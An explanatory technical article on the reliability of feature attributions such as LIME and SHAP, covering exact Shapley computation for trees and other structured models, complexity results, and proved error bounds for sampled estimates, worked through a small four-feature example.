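# Reliability of approximate feature attributions, and precise local explanations for models with many features

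## What LIME and SHAP compute, and where errors enter

A local explanation describes why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input, such as why a credit model turned down an applicant or why an image classifier labelled a photograph a beagle. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature (the applicant's income, a patch of the photograph) a number for its contribution to the output. Large tree ensembles and neural networks involve too many operations for anyone to work out the reasons from their parameters, so people want a separate explanation, partly for legal reasons. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, cite the "right to explanation" in the European Union's data protection regulation and the notices that American lenders owe applicants under the Equal Credit Opportunity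 Act.

The two dominant methods in practice are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017). The general versions of both work on any model, because they only run it on altered copies of the input and record the outputs. The exact scores depend on every possible alteration, and the number of alterations doubles with each added feature. For an input with d features, a user therefore runs the model on only m altered copies, usually a tiny fraction of the total, and gets an estimate. The accuracy of that estimate is separate from the usefulness of the exact score, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

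LIME and SHAP both describe an altered input by a subset S of the features. Both methods keep the features in S at their actual values and treat the rest as missing. The subset is called a coalition, or a mask when written as a string of ones and zeros. The value function v(S) is the model's output given only the features in S.

Most models do not accept inputs with missing features, so someone has to decide what "missing" means. Chen and colleagues distinguish three common definitions. Baseline removal replaces each missing feature with a fixed reference value, such as zero or the average. Marginal removal draws the missing features from the data without regard to the features still present, and averages the model's outputs. Conditional removal also averages the outputs, but draws only values that are plausible given the features still present.

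The running example is the model f = 2·x1 + x2·x3·x4, with an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros. The model outputs 3 for the input and 0 for the baseline. So v(S) is 2 if S contains feature 1, plus 1 if S contains all of features 2, 3 and 4. The product has interaction order three, meaning it adds nothing unless all three of its features are present. With d = 4 there are only 16 coalitions, so a reader can check every number below by hand.

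### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) bases LIME on the idea that a model too complicated to describe everywhere may be simple near one input. LIME first describes the input in units a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or an image's superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels). It then draws random masks, choosing at random how many units to keep and then which ones. It deletes dropped words from the text and turns dropped superpixels grey. For a row of a table, it replaces a dropped value with a draw from a suitable distribution or with a reference value, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME variants. LIME then runs the model on every altered input.

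LIME weights each altered input by its closeness to the original, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a distance (cosine for text, Euclidean for images) and σ sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. Finally, it fits a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the original model near this input. The surrogate has the form g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d, where z is the mask, and the fit minimises the weighted squared difference between g and the recorded outputs. The explanation consists of at most K nonzero coefficients, which LIME selects with the lasso, a regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then sets by least squares.

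LIME limits an explanation to K features so that people can understand it. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand it, even if they can see every weight. Running the model takes up nearly all the computing time. With 5,000 altered inputs, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016, and explaining one from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

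### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

SHAP starts from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff among players who contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on that rule, following earlier work that had already applied it to predictions. The features are the players and v is the payoff. The Shapley value of feature i is

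$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where N is the set of all d features. The bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i, the change in v when i joins a coalition S that lacks it. The fraction in front gives every coalition size the same total weight. It is also the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when the features arrive in random order, so the Shapley value is the average change that i makes on arrival.

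In the example, feature 2 changes v only when it joins a coalition that already contains features 3 and 4. The two such coalitions are {3, 4}, with weight 1/12, and {1, 3, 4}, with weight 1/4, for a total of 1/3. The same calculation gives 1/3 for features 3 and 4. Feature 1 increases v by 2 whenever it joins a coalition. The Shapley values of features 1 to 4 are therefore 2, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3.

Four axioms single out this formula. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state them as follows, in slightly different words:

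- Efficiency: the scores add up to the output with all features minus the output with none.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that never changes v scores zero.
- Linearity: if v is a weighted sum of two value functions, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

The proof that only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms also shows how it treats interactions. Any value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of simple games, each of which has value 1 when every feature in some group T is present and 0 otherwise. In each simple game, the null-player axiom requires features outside T to get zero, and symmetry and efficiency require each feature in T to get 1/|T|. Linearity then requires the attributions for v to be the weighted sum of the attributions for these games. The running example is 2 times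 the game on {1} plus the game on {2, 3, 4}. The Shapley value always splits an interaction among three features equally, whatever the features are.

Applied directly, the formula needs v for all 2^d coalitions. A second route to the same numbers, which game theorists and econometricians had found earlier and which Lundberg and Lee brought to model explanation, goes through regression. Take an additive surrogate of the kind LIME fits and choose its coefficients to minimise

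$$\sum_{0<|S|<d}\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\Big(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2$$

while forcing the surrogate to match v exactly on the empty coalition and on the full one. The minimising coefficients are the Shapley values. For d = 4 the weights are 1/4 for coalitions of one or three features and 1/8 for coalitions of two, and solving the problem gives 2, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 again. At the two extremes the weight formula divides by zero, which is where the two constraints come from. As *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) notes, software can instead assign those two coalitions a very large weight, such as a million.

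KernelSHAP solves this regression on a sample of coalitions instead of all 2^d. Each evaluation helps estimate all d scores, whereas averaging marginal contributions separately for each feature uses each evaluation for only one score. Covert and Lee (2020) showed in *Improving KernelSHAP* that the estimate converges to the exact Shapley values as m grows. They could not prove that it is unbiased at a finite m, but in 250 runs on a prediction from census income data, almost all of its error was random rather than systematic. The section "Proved error bounds for sampled Shapley values" covers the sample sizes that guarantee a given accuracy.

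LIME and KernelSHAP both fit an additive surrogate to masked inputs, but they can disagree even without sampling noise. Suppose LIME draws every coalition equally often, weights them all equally and keeps all four features. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) proved in *Kernel Banzhaf* that least squares over all 2^d coalitions with equal weights returns the Banzhaf values, a game-theoretic alternative to Shapley values. A feature's Banzhaf value is the unweighted average of its marginal contributions to the coalitions that lack it. Feature 2 makes a difference to two of the eight coalitions that lack it, so its score is 2/8. The four scores are 2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4.

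LIME's scores sum to 2.75, although the output rose by 3. The fitted intercept is −1/4, so the surrogate gives 2.5 for the input it is supposed to explain. LIME and SHAP disagree here because they average the same marginal contributions with different weights, not because either has made a mistake, so further evaluations will not make their scores agree. Narrowing the kernel also changes LIME's scores. As σ shrinks, the scores of features 2, 3 and 4 each rise towards 1, which is how much the output falls when any one of them is missing. (The section "What LIME converges to, and how many samples it needs" covers the general large-sample behaviour.) Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's usual settings are heuristic choices that do not recover the Shapley values, and so must violate at least one of the properties that together define those values uniquely. That is true, but it is a drawback only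 for someone who wants those properties.

### Sufficient feature sets and rules

Some local explanations are sets of features rather than lists of scores. A set of features is sufficient if holding them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. If no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee, the set is an abductive explanation. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, read such a set as a logical rule that if these features have these values, then the model predicts this class. The rule must hold at every point of the feature space, including points that no data set contains.

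The example model becomes a classifier if each feature is 0 or 1 and the model accepts when f is at least 1. Feature 1 alone is enough for acceptance. Features 2, 3 and 4 together are also enough, and none of those three can be dropped. The abductive explanations are therefore {1} and {2, 3, 4}. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise, so all four features are relevant here. If acceptance instead requires f to be at least 2, the only abductive explanation is {1}, and the other three features are irrelevant.

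Proving that a rule holds for every possible input takes a lot of computation for a large model, so a user may settle for a rule that nearly always holds. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed rules of this kind. In its example, a sentiment classifier reads "This movie is not bad", and the rule is that if the words "not" and "bad" are both present, the model almost always predicts a positive review. A rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same prediction as the input being explained, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it. Both depend on the distribution of altered inputs used to measure them. The method searches for the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision, with high probability, reaches a set level (0.95 in the original paper). *MAnchors* (2025) proposes a way to speed up the search while keeping the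 same objective.

In the example with acceptance at 1, suppose each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The rule "x1 = 1" has precision 1 and coverage 1/2. The rule "x2 = 1 and x3 = 1" has precision 3/4 and coverage 1/4, because the model rejects when x1 and x4 are both 0. Adding "x4 = 1" raises precision to 1 but halves coverage to 1/8. One clear advantage of a rule over a list of weights is that it specifies which inputs it applies to. Someone shown that "not" counted in favour of a positive review cannot tell from the weight alone whether "not" will do the same in the next sentence.

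### What counts as many features

The kind of difficulty changes at roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 features. The table compares the number of coalitions with the number of model evaluations that the SHAP library's kernel explainer uses by default to explain one prediction, which is 2d + 2,048 for d features.

| Features (d) | Coalitions (2^d) | Default evaluations (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,068 |
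| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2,248 |
| 1,000 | about 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 4,048 |

At 10 features the default budget exceeds the number of coalitions, so no estimation is needed. The SHAP documentation recommends full enumeration up to about 15 features that differ from the background data, and Sarpong and Commey put the general limit near 20. At 100 features every model-agnostic score for an arbitrary model is an estimate from a tiny fraction of the coalitions, though the default budget still allows about twenty evaluations per feature. At 1,000 features it allows about four per feature, which is uncomfortably close to the minimum. A regression with d unknown coefficients needs at least d independent observations to have a unique solution, unless something else is assumed, for instance that most of the coefficients are zero. SHAP's kernel explainer now makes a similar assumption by default. Since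 version 0.47.0 it has kept only ten features unless the user changes the setting, so at d = 1,000 the other 990 receive scores of zero.

The computation needed for exact Shapley values depends on the number of features in the explanation, d, which can be far smaller than the number of inputs to the model. A photograph of 300 by 300 pixels has 90,000 pixels, but dividing it into 50 superpixels makes d = 50. Tokens can likewise be grouped into words or sentences. Another form of grouping keeps the individual features but arranges them in a tree and restricts which coalitions count, so that branches enter or leave mostly as a block. The resulting scores are called Owen values. According to SHAP's *Exact explainer* page, the computation needed to calculate them exactly grows with d² on a balanced tree, compared with 2^d for Shapley values. This extends exact computation to about 100 features.

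Grouping features limits what an explanation can show. A superpixel's score does not reveal which pixels inside it mattered, and some model behaviour cannot be expressed in terms of the chosen groups at all. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. The tint covers the whole image, so the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain the label.

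### Four sources of error

The most obvious source of error is using too few evaluations. Estimation error is the gap between an attribution computed from m evaluations and the value the same method would give with unlimited evaluations. Suppose that, instead of enumerating coalitions, we estimate the score of feature 2 by adding the features in random order and recording how much the output changes when feature 2 is added. The change is 1 in a third of the orders and 0 in the rest. Ten random orders give an estimate of 1/3 with a standard deviation of about 0.15, nearly half the score itself. With a thousand orders, the standard deviation falls to about 0.015. These figures are the same if the three-way product is part of a model with 400 features, but each order then takes 401 evaluations. Estimation error is the easiest of the four errors to manage, because more computing reduces it and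 its size can be measured by repeating the run.

Sampling more coalitions does not correct errors in the estimated value function. Under marginal or conditional removal, v(S) is an average that the software estimates from a limited set of background rows or from a fitted model of how the features depend on one another. If those estimates are off, KernelSHAP still converges, but to the Shapley values of the wrong v. With 100 background rows, each coalition requires 100 model runs, so using more rows leaves less computation for sampling coalitions. SHAP's documentation advises users with larger problems to summarise the background or use a single reference value.

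An estimate of v can be wrong only relative to a chosen definition of v, and that choice also changes the scores. If the baseline for feature 4 is 1 instead of 0, the exact Shapley values in the example become 2, 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Sarpong and Commey call a case like this "disagreement without error", since each answer is right for its own baseline.

A surrogate may also be too simple for the model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in the original LIME paper that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested reporting the surrogate's fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs. That helps, but a single high fidelity figure can hide a poor fit to an interaction between features. Over the 16 coalitions of the example, the equal-weight surrogate accounts for 94 per cent of the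 variance in the model's output, nearly all of which comes from the large additive effect of feature 1. It captures only 43 per cent of the variance that comes from the product x2·x3·x4.

Exact Shapley values are also limited by their additive form. The model 2·x1 + (x2 + x3 + x4)/3 has no interactions, and its Shapley values for the same input and baseline are again 2, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3. These four numbers cannot distinguish the two models, even when computed exactly.

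The remaining source of error is a mismatch between what a score measures and what the user wants to know. Someone who reads 1/3 as "without feature 2 the output would have been lower by a third" is wrong, because in the example it would have fallen by 1. Someone who wants to know why the model accepted, when the threshold is 2, learns from the Shapley values of f that features 2, 3 and 4 each contributed, although no change to them could have affected the decision. This is easily fixed by explaining the decision instead of the underlying output, which changes the scores to 1, 0, 0, 0. That fix does not always work, and Marques-Silva and Huang argue that even exact Shapley values of a yes-or-no classifier can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more broadly that the game-theoretic formulation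 does not match its proposed uses, and advises against Shapley-based explanations outside narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. How far one accepts that depends on how often users want to know about average marginal contributions. A data scientist looking for a leaked variable may need little more than a rough ranking, but a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change needs information that an average over coalitions was not designed to provide.

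## When exact Shapley values can be computed

The Shapley formula uses v for all 2^d coalitions, and each value affects the scores. If v(S) rises by 1 for one coalition S and stays the same for all the others, the score of each feature in S rises by 1 divided by d·C(d−1, |S|−1), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This increase is never zero, and with d = 4 and a coalition of two features, it is 1/12. So a method that only runs the model cannot determine the exact scores of an arbitrary model if it skips even one coalition.

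With 100 features and a coalition of 50, the same formula gives a change of about 2 × 10⁻³¹. Skipping some coalitions therefore has little effect on an estimate, but computing exact scores for many features requires knowing how the model works internally.

### Models with an easy expected output

In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) worked out which kinds of model allow exact Shapley values to be computed efficiently. Their main theorem assumes that the features are statistically independent, that each takes finitely many values with known probabilities, and that v(S) averages the output over the missing features. (Marginal and conditional removal coincide when features are independent.) Under these assumptions, the Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) if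 and only if the model's expected output can.

Half of the proof follows from efficiency, the property that the scores add up to the model's output minus its expected output. Anyone who has the scores can therefore find the expected output by subtraction. The other half uses random coalitions, which each feature joins independently with probability t. Missing features are drawn from their distributions. The features of the resulting input are still independent, but each is more likely to have its actual value, so the average of v over these coalitions is the model's expected output under a different set of probabilities. This average is a polynomial in t, and its coefficients determine the total value of all coalitions of each size. Computing the average at d values of t is enough to recover those totals, which are sufficient to calculate the Shapley values because the weights in the Shapley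 formula depend only on coalition size.

Expected outputs are easy to compute for linear regression by plugging in the average of each feature. They are also easy to compute for decision trees, because each input reaches exactly one leaf. The expected output is each leaf's value times the probability of reaching it, summed over the leaves. Random forests and boosted trees add up many trees, so their expected outputs are easy to compute too.

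Exact Shapley values are surprisingly hard to compute for logistic regression. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing the model's expected probability is #P-hard, even if every combination of binary features is equally likely. #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting the inputs that satisfy a logical formula, and a fast algorithm for any #P-hard problem would solve every problem in the class quickly. Their proof uses the problem of counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. They multiply the numbers by a large constant, use the results as the weights of a logistic regression, and recover the number of equal splits from its average output. The problem is also #P-hard for neural networks with sigmoid activations, because a logistic regression is such a network with one neuron. These results concern the worst case. If the features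 are binary and the weights are small whole numbers, a program can compute the expected output quickly by tabulating the possible sums.

Dependent features make things much worse under conditional removal. Exact scores can then be intractable even for a model that simply outputs one of its features. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved this for two kinds of distribution:

- In a naive Bayes distribution, all features depend on one common feature and are otherwise independent. Deciding whether a score exceeds a given threshold is then NP-hard.
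- In an empirical distribution, only the rows of a data set can occur. Computing the scores is then #P-hard, although the expected output takes a single pass through the data.

Marginal removal avoids this difficulty for the one-feature model. The other features never change the output, so their Shapley values are zero however strongly they correlate with the feature the model uses.

### Logical circuits and the limits of approximation

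Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, studied yes-or-no classifiers built from AND, OR and NOT gates. They gave a polynomial-time algorithm for computing exact Shapley values when the circuit is deterministic and decomposable. A circuit is deterministic if no two inputs to the same OR gate can be true at once, and decomposable if the inputs to each AND gate have no features in common. The theorem assumes independent features with known probabilities, and it covers both binary features and features with any finite number of values.

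The running example, with acceptance at 1, accepts if "x1, or x2 and x3 and x4" is true. This formula is decomposable, but it is not deterministic because both sides of the "or" are true when all four features are 1. Rewriting it as "x1, or not x1 and x2 and x3 and x4" makes it deterministic as well. Probabilities then add at the OR gate and multiply at the AND gate, so one pass through the circuit gives the expected output. The algorithm also keeps separate totals for each coalition size. It takes time proportional to the circuit's size times d², if each arithmetic operation counts as one step. Decision trees are a special case, since their paths exclude one another.

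Without either property the problem is #P-hard, even when all inputs are equally likely. This again follows from efficiency. The example classifier accepts 9 of the 16 possible inputs, so the four scores for the all-ones input add up to 1 − 9/16 = 7/16. Anyone who could compute such scores quickly could use their sum to count the inputs that any circuit accepts.

Accepting a small percentage error may not make Shapley values quick to compute. For formulas that join groups of ANDs with ORs, as the example does, a fast randomised algorithm can count the accepted inputs to within any chosen percentage. Arenas and colleagues proved that no such algorithm exists for the Shapley values of these formulas unless NP = RP. NP = RP would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which few computer scientists believe.

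Any percentage of zero is zero, so an algorithm with a guaranteed percentage error must return exactly zero when the true score is zero. It can therefore test whether a score is zero. Suppose we add a new feature x to any formula of this kind and explain the prediction of "formula or x" for an input with x = 1. The score of x is zero only if the original formula is true for every possible input, since otherwise x sometimes changes the prediction. Deciding whether a formula is always true is as hard as any problem in NP.

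Arenas and colleagues extended the result to formulas without negation and with at most two features in each AND, where checking whether the formula is always true is trivial. They also proved, under a similar assumption, that no fast algorithm can reliably determine which of two features has the higher score.

The proof rules out guarantees of the form "within 10 per cent of the true score", but sampling can still guarantee an estimate "within 0.01 of it". If the original formula has 50 features and is false for a single input, the score of x can be below 10⁻¹⁷, and almost anyone would accept an estimate of zero. Sampling can also separate scores that differ by an appreciable amount, so the hard cases for ranking must be near-ties.

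### TreeSHAP

The best-known exact algorithm is TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. Its original version has its own value function, called path-dependent, which computes v(S) by moving down the tree from the root. At a split on a feature in S, it follows the branch that the input takes. At a split on a feature not in S, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way. The weighted average of the leaf values reached is v(S).

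For example, the product x2·x3·x4 can be written as a tree that checks the three features one after another, with one leaf of value 1 and the others of value 0. Suppose half of the training rows go each way at every split. For the all-ones input, each missing feature halves the weight that reaches the leaf with value 1, so v(S) is 1/8 when all three features are missing and 1 when none is.

Repeating this for every coalition would take 2^d passes through the tree. TreeSHAP makes a single pass and handles all coalitions together, grouped by size:

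1. For each feature on the path, it records the share of weight that continues if the feature is missing (1/2 in the example), and a 1 or 0 for whether the input itself goes this way.
2. At each split, a step called EXTEND updates the total weight for every coalition size. Each coalition so far becomes two. One leaves the new feature out, and its weight shrinks by the recorded share. The other includes the feature, and keeps its weight only if the input goes this way.
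3. If a path splits on the same feature twice, a step called UNWIND removes the earlier entry, and EXTEND adds a combined one.
4. At a leaf, UNWIND removes one feature at a time, which leaves the totals for coalitions of the other features. TreeSHAP combines these using the Shapley weights. It multiplies the result by the leaf value and by the difference between the two numbers recorded for the feature, and adds this to the feature's score.

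For feature 2 in the example, coalitions of the other two features send an average weight to the leaf of 1/4 at size zero, 1/2 at size one and 1 at size two. The average of these is 7/12. Adding feature 2 raises its own factor from 1/2 to 1, so its score is 7/12 × 1/2 = 7/24. Features 3 and 4 get the same score, and the three scores add up to 7/8, the rise in v from 1/8 to 1.

Shapley values are linear, so a feature's score for an ensemble is the sum of its scores across the leaves of every tree. With T trees of at most L leaves and depth D, the running time is proportional to T·L·D². *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) explains that the D² factor arises because each leaf needs up to D UNWIND steps, and each step loops over up to D coalition sizes. The total number of features has little effect on the running time. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 input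 features, in 0.08 seconds.

They presented the path-dependent value function as an estimate of the conditional expectation, but it can be wrong even on a tiny data set. Van den Broeck and colleagues give an example with two binary features and six rows, in which (0,0) and (1,1) occur twice each and (0,1) and (1,0) once each. Suppose only x2 = 0 is known. Two of the three matching rows have x1 = 0, so the correct weight for x1 = 0 is 2/3. A tree that splits on x1 first gives it 1/2, because half of all rows have x1 = 0. A tree that computes the same function but splits on x2 first gives 2/3. Two models with identical outputs can therefore get different explanations. A fast algorithm for the correct scores is unlikely, since computing true conditional scores over the rows of a data set is #P-hard for trees too.

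The interventional version of TreeSHAP uses marginal removal instead. It computes the scores against one background row at a time and then averages them. For one leaf and one row, the scores depend only on which features on the path would block the input and which would block the background row. A coalition reaches the leaf if it includes every feature that blocks only the background row and none that blocks only the input. With an all-zeros background row, feature 2 scores 1/3, the baseline value from the previous section. The result depends only on the model's outputs, not on the layout of the tree, but the running time grows with the number of background rows. According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026), the path-dependent version remains the most widely used because it is fast.

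### Replacing coalitions with an integral

Several methods from 2026 drop the bookkeeping by coalition size and compute an integral instead. Let S_t be a random coalition that each feature other than i joins independently with probability t. Then

$$\phi_i=\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\big[v(S_t\cup\{i\})-v(S_t)\big]\,dt$$

The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced this formula in 1972. It works because a particular coalition of size s occurs with probability tˢ(1−t)^(d−s−1), and the integral of this probability over t from 0 to 1 equals the Shapley weight.

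For most models the expectation inside the integral is no easier to compute than the original sum. For one leaf of a tree, however, v(S) is a product with one factor per feature on the path. Since features join independently, the average of the product is the product of the averages. In the example, a feature's factor is 1 if it is present and 1/2 if it is missing, so its average is (1+t)/2. The score of feature 2 is

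$$\Big(1-\tfrac12\Big)\int_0^1\Big(\frac{1+t}{2}\Big)^2dt=\frac{7}{24}$$

which agrees with TreeSHAP. A program can find such an integral by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a weighted sum of the function's values at a few fixed points. With n points it is exact for any polynomial of degree up to 2n − 1. A path with k different features gives a polynomial of degree at most k − 1, so k/2 points, rounded up, are enough. The example needs two.

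*TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) was the first to apply this approach to trees. Wettenstein and colleagues then fixed the number of points at eight, regardless of tree depth. Eight points give exact values for paths with up to 16 different features. For paths with more features the values are approximate, but in their experiments the error was indistinguishable from the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. Across 12 XGBoost models, their method was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. The largest speedup was on a model of 1,000 deep trees trained on clothing images with 784 pixels, where 1,000 explanations took 0.78 seconds instead of 8.3. XGBoost has since merged the code as a replacement for TreeSHAP.

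In the same experiments, TreeSHAP's scores no longer added up to the right total on trees deeper than 32 levels, because the algorithm subtracts large numbers that are nearly equal, which magnifies rounding errors. Quadrature avoids those subtractions, so it is more accurate than TreeSHAP on very deep trees, even though only TreeSHAP is exact in theory.

### Other structured models

For a linear model under marginal removal, the exact Shapley value of feature i is its weight times the difference between its actual value and its average.

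*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) applies the integral to any model that is a sum of products with one factor per feature, such as the Cox model from survival analysis, which multiplies together one risk factor per measurement. The paper also derives an error bound. The program computes this bound from the factors before it starts and uses it to choose how many quadrature points it needs for a given accuracy. That number stays small when many of the factors are close to 1.

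They tested this on a Cox model of brain tumours with 396,065 features. The exact calculation used 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient on a graphics processor. With a permitted error of one millionth, 41 to 53 points were enough, and the time fell to 0.36 seconds. No score differed from the exact calculation by more than 0.0000002. The guarantee does not cover rounding errors or any error from using too few background rows.

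The same method covers support vector machines, Gaussian processes and other kernel methods, provided that the kernel (the function that measures how similar two inputs are) is a product of one factor per feature. Gaussian processes predict from similarity to known cases and also estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) fits a Gaussian process to a sample of coalition values and computes the Shapley values of the fit exactly. With quadrature, the computation in the most demanding part of that calculation grows with the square of d instead of the fourth power.

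*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) lists graph neural networks among the models that have exact algorithms. These networks pass information between neighbouring nodes of a graph. If the output is a sum over nodes, and each term depends on at most k nearby nodes, the linearity of Shapley values splits the problem into small ones with at most 2^k coalitions each. This helps only when neighbourhoods are small. Tensor networks, which represent a very large table of numbers as linked products of small tables, are another extension of the product structure that Mohammadi and colleagues describe.

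### What "exact" covers

A Shapley value is exact only with respect to a particular model, output and value function. Changing any of these can greatly change the amount of computation required.

| Model | Output explained | Treatment of missing features | Exact computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | prediction | marginal | simple formula |
| Logistic regression | log-odds | marginal | simple formula |
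| Logistic regression | odds | marginal, from background rows | polynomial time |
| Logistic regression | probability | independent features | #P-hard |
| Tree ensemble | prediction | path-dependent | polynomial time |
| Tree ensemble | prediction | marginal, from background rows | polynomial time, growing with the number of rows |
| Linear regression or tree ensemble | prediction | conditional, from the rows of a data set | #P-hard |
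| Neural network with sigmoid activations | output | independent features | #P-hard |

The three outputs of logistic regression contain the same information about any single case, but their Shapley values measure different things. A lender cannot use exact scores for the log-odds to find how much income changed an applicant's probability of default. Similarly, 7/24 and 1/3 are both exact scores for feature 2 in the same product.

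Some tractable value functions are also hard to interpret. In their speed tests on kernel models, Mohammadi and colleagues replaced each missing feature's factor with 1. For the kernel they used, a factor of 1 means that the feature's value exactly matches the training example's value. The replacement therefore treats a missing feature as if it matched every training example, which is impossible unless all the examples have the same value for that feature.

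Apart from rounding, rerunning an exact method gives the same scores, so if two exact methods disagree, they must differ in the model, the output or the value function. Exact scores are also useful for testing estimators (see "Benchmarks against exact Shapley values"), but being exact does not make them a good guide to which features matter (see "Cases in which exact Shapley values mislead").

Most large neural networks fall outside all of these classes. Arenas and colleagues mention work that converts binary networks into deterministic, decomposable circuits, but this conversion cannot be fast for all networks unless #P-hard problems can be solved quickly. Another option is to train a tree ensemble to imitate the network and run TreeSHAP on the ensemble. The scores are exact for the trees, but Fumagalli and colleagues point out that they may never converge to the network's own Shapley values,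 however many evaluations are used in training, unless the trees can reproduce the network or a further step corrects for the difference.

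## Proved error bounds for sampled Shapley values

When no exact method applies, a proved error bound gives a number of evaluations of v sufficient for a chosen accuracy. The bounds below assume that each evaluation is exact.

### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling averages each feature's marginal contributions over random orderings of the features, as in the earlier estimate for feature 2. Each ordering takes about d evaluations and gives one marginal contribution per feature.

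Suppose every marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, as it must if the model outputs a probability. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded random quantities, then limits the chance that an average over k orders misses the true score by ε or more. That chance is at most 2·exp(−kε²/2). With d features, the chance that at least one score misses is at most d times as large, a step called the union bound. Setting the result equal to δ, the acceptable chance of failure, gives

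$$k=\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

By this bound, about 166,000 sampled orders, or 17 million evaluations, are enough to keep the error within 0.01 on all of 100 features with 95 per cent confidence. For 1,000 features, the figures are about 212,000 orders and 210 million evaluations. Increasing the number of features d tenfold therefore increases the evaluations about 13-fold, which is close to linear growth, even though the number of coalitions increases by a factor of 2⁹⁰⁰.

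The near-linear growth in evaluations assumes that the permitted error stays at 0.01, but the scores shrink as features are added. If the output lies between 0 and 1, the scores add up to at most 1, so the average score of 1,000 features is at most 0.001, a tenth of the permitted error. Reducing the permitted error to 0.001 multiplies the number of evaluations by 100, to about 21 billion.

The bound also allows for the worst possible model, in which marginal contributions alternate between −1 and 1. In most models they vary much less, so fewer orders are needed. In the running example, f = 2·x1 + x2·x3·x4, about 8,500 orders are enough to get the score of feature 2 within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. A user can estimate the standard error from the sample by dividing the standard deviation of the recorded contributions by √k.

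Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) derived similar error bars for KernelSHAP in *Shapley Values*. They proved that its errors approach a normal distribution as the sample grows, and that a user can estimate the variances without extra evaluations. They ran KernelSHAP 1,000 times at each of several sample sizes on a model with four features, and the predicted spread was already accurate at 256 sampled coalitions.

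Error bars of this kind are large-sample approximations and can fail badly in small samples. Suppose a feature matters only through a product of 20 features. It then changes the output only when it arrives last of the 20, which happens in one order out of 20. There is an 8 per cent chance that this happens in none of 50 sampled orders, in which case the estimated score and its standard error are both 0. Hoeffding's bound remains valid in small samples, but it requires a much larger sample to guarantee the same margin of error.

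### Bounding all the scores together

The factor ln(2d/δ) in the permutation bound comes from treating each feature separately. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, removed the dependence on d from the logarithm by bounding the total error, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Their bound applies to an unbiased relative of KernelSHAP that takes a weighted average of the sampled values of v instead of solving a regression. If v always lies between −C and C, the total error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ after

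$$m=\frac{4\,d\,D\,C^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta},\qquad D=\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{d-1}\frac{1}{\sqrt{s(d-s)}}\Big)^2$$

evaluations. D is always less than π², about 9.9. The estimator draws a coalition's size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(d−s)), which Li and colleagues proved to be the unique choice that minimises this bound.

If a model's output lies between 0 and 1, subtracting 1/2 gives C = 1/2 and leaves the Shapley values unchanged, because adding a constant to v doesn't affect them. For 100 features and 95 per cent confidence, a total error of 0.1, or a root-mean-square error of 0.01 per feature, takes about 300,000 evaluations. The same root-mean-square error for 1,000 features takes about 340,000 evaluations.

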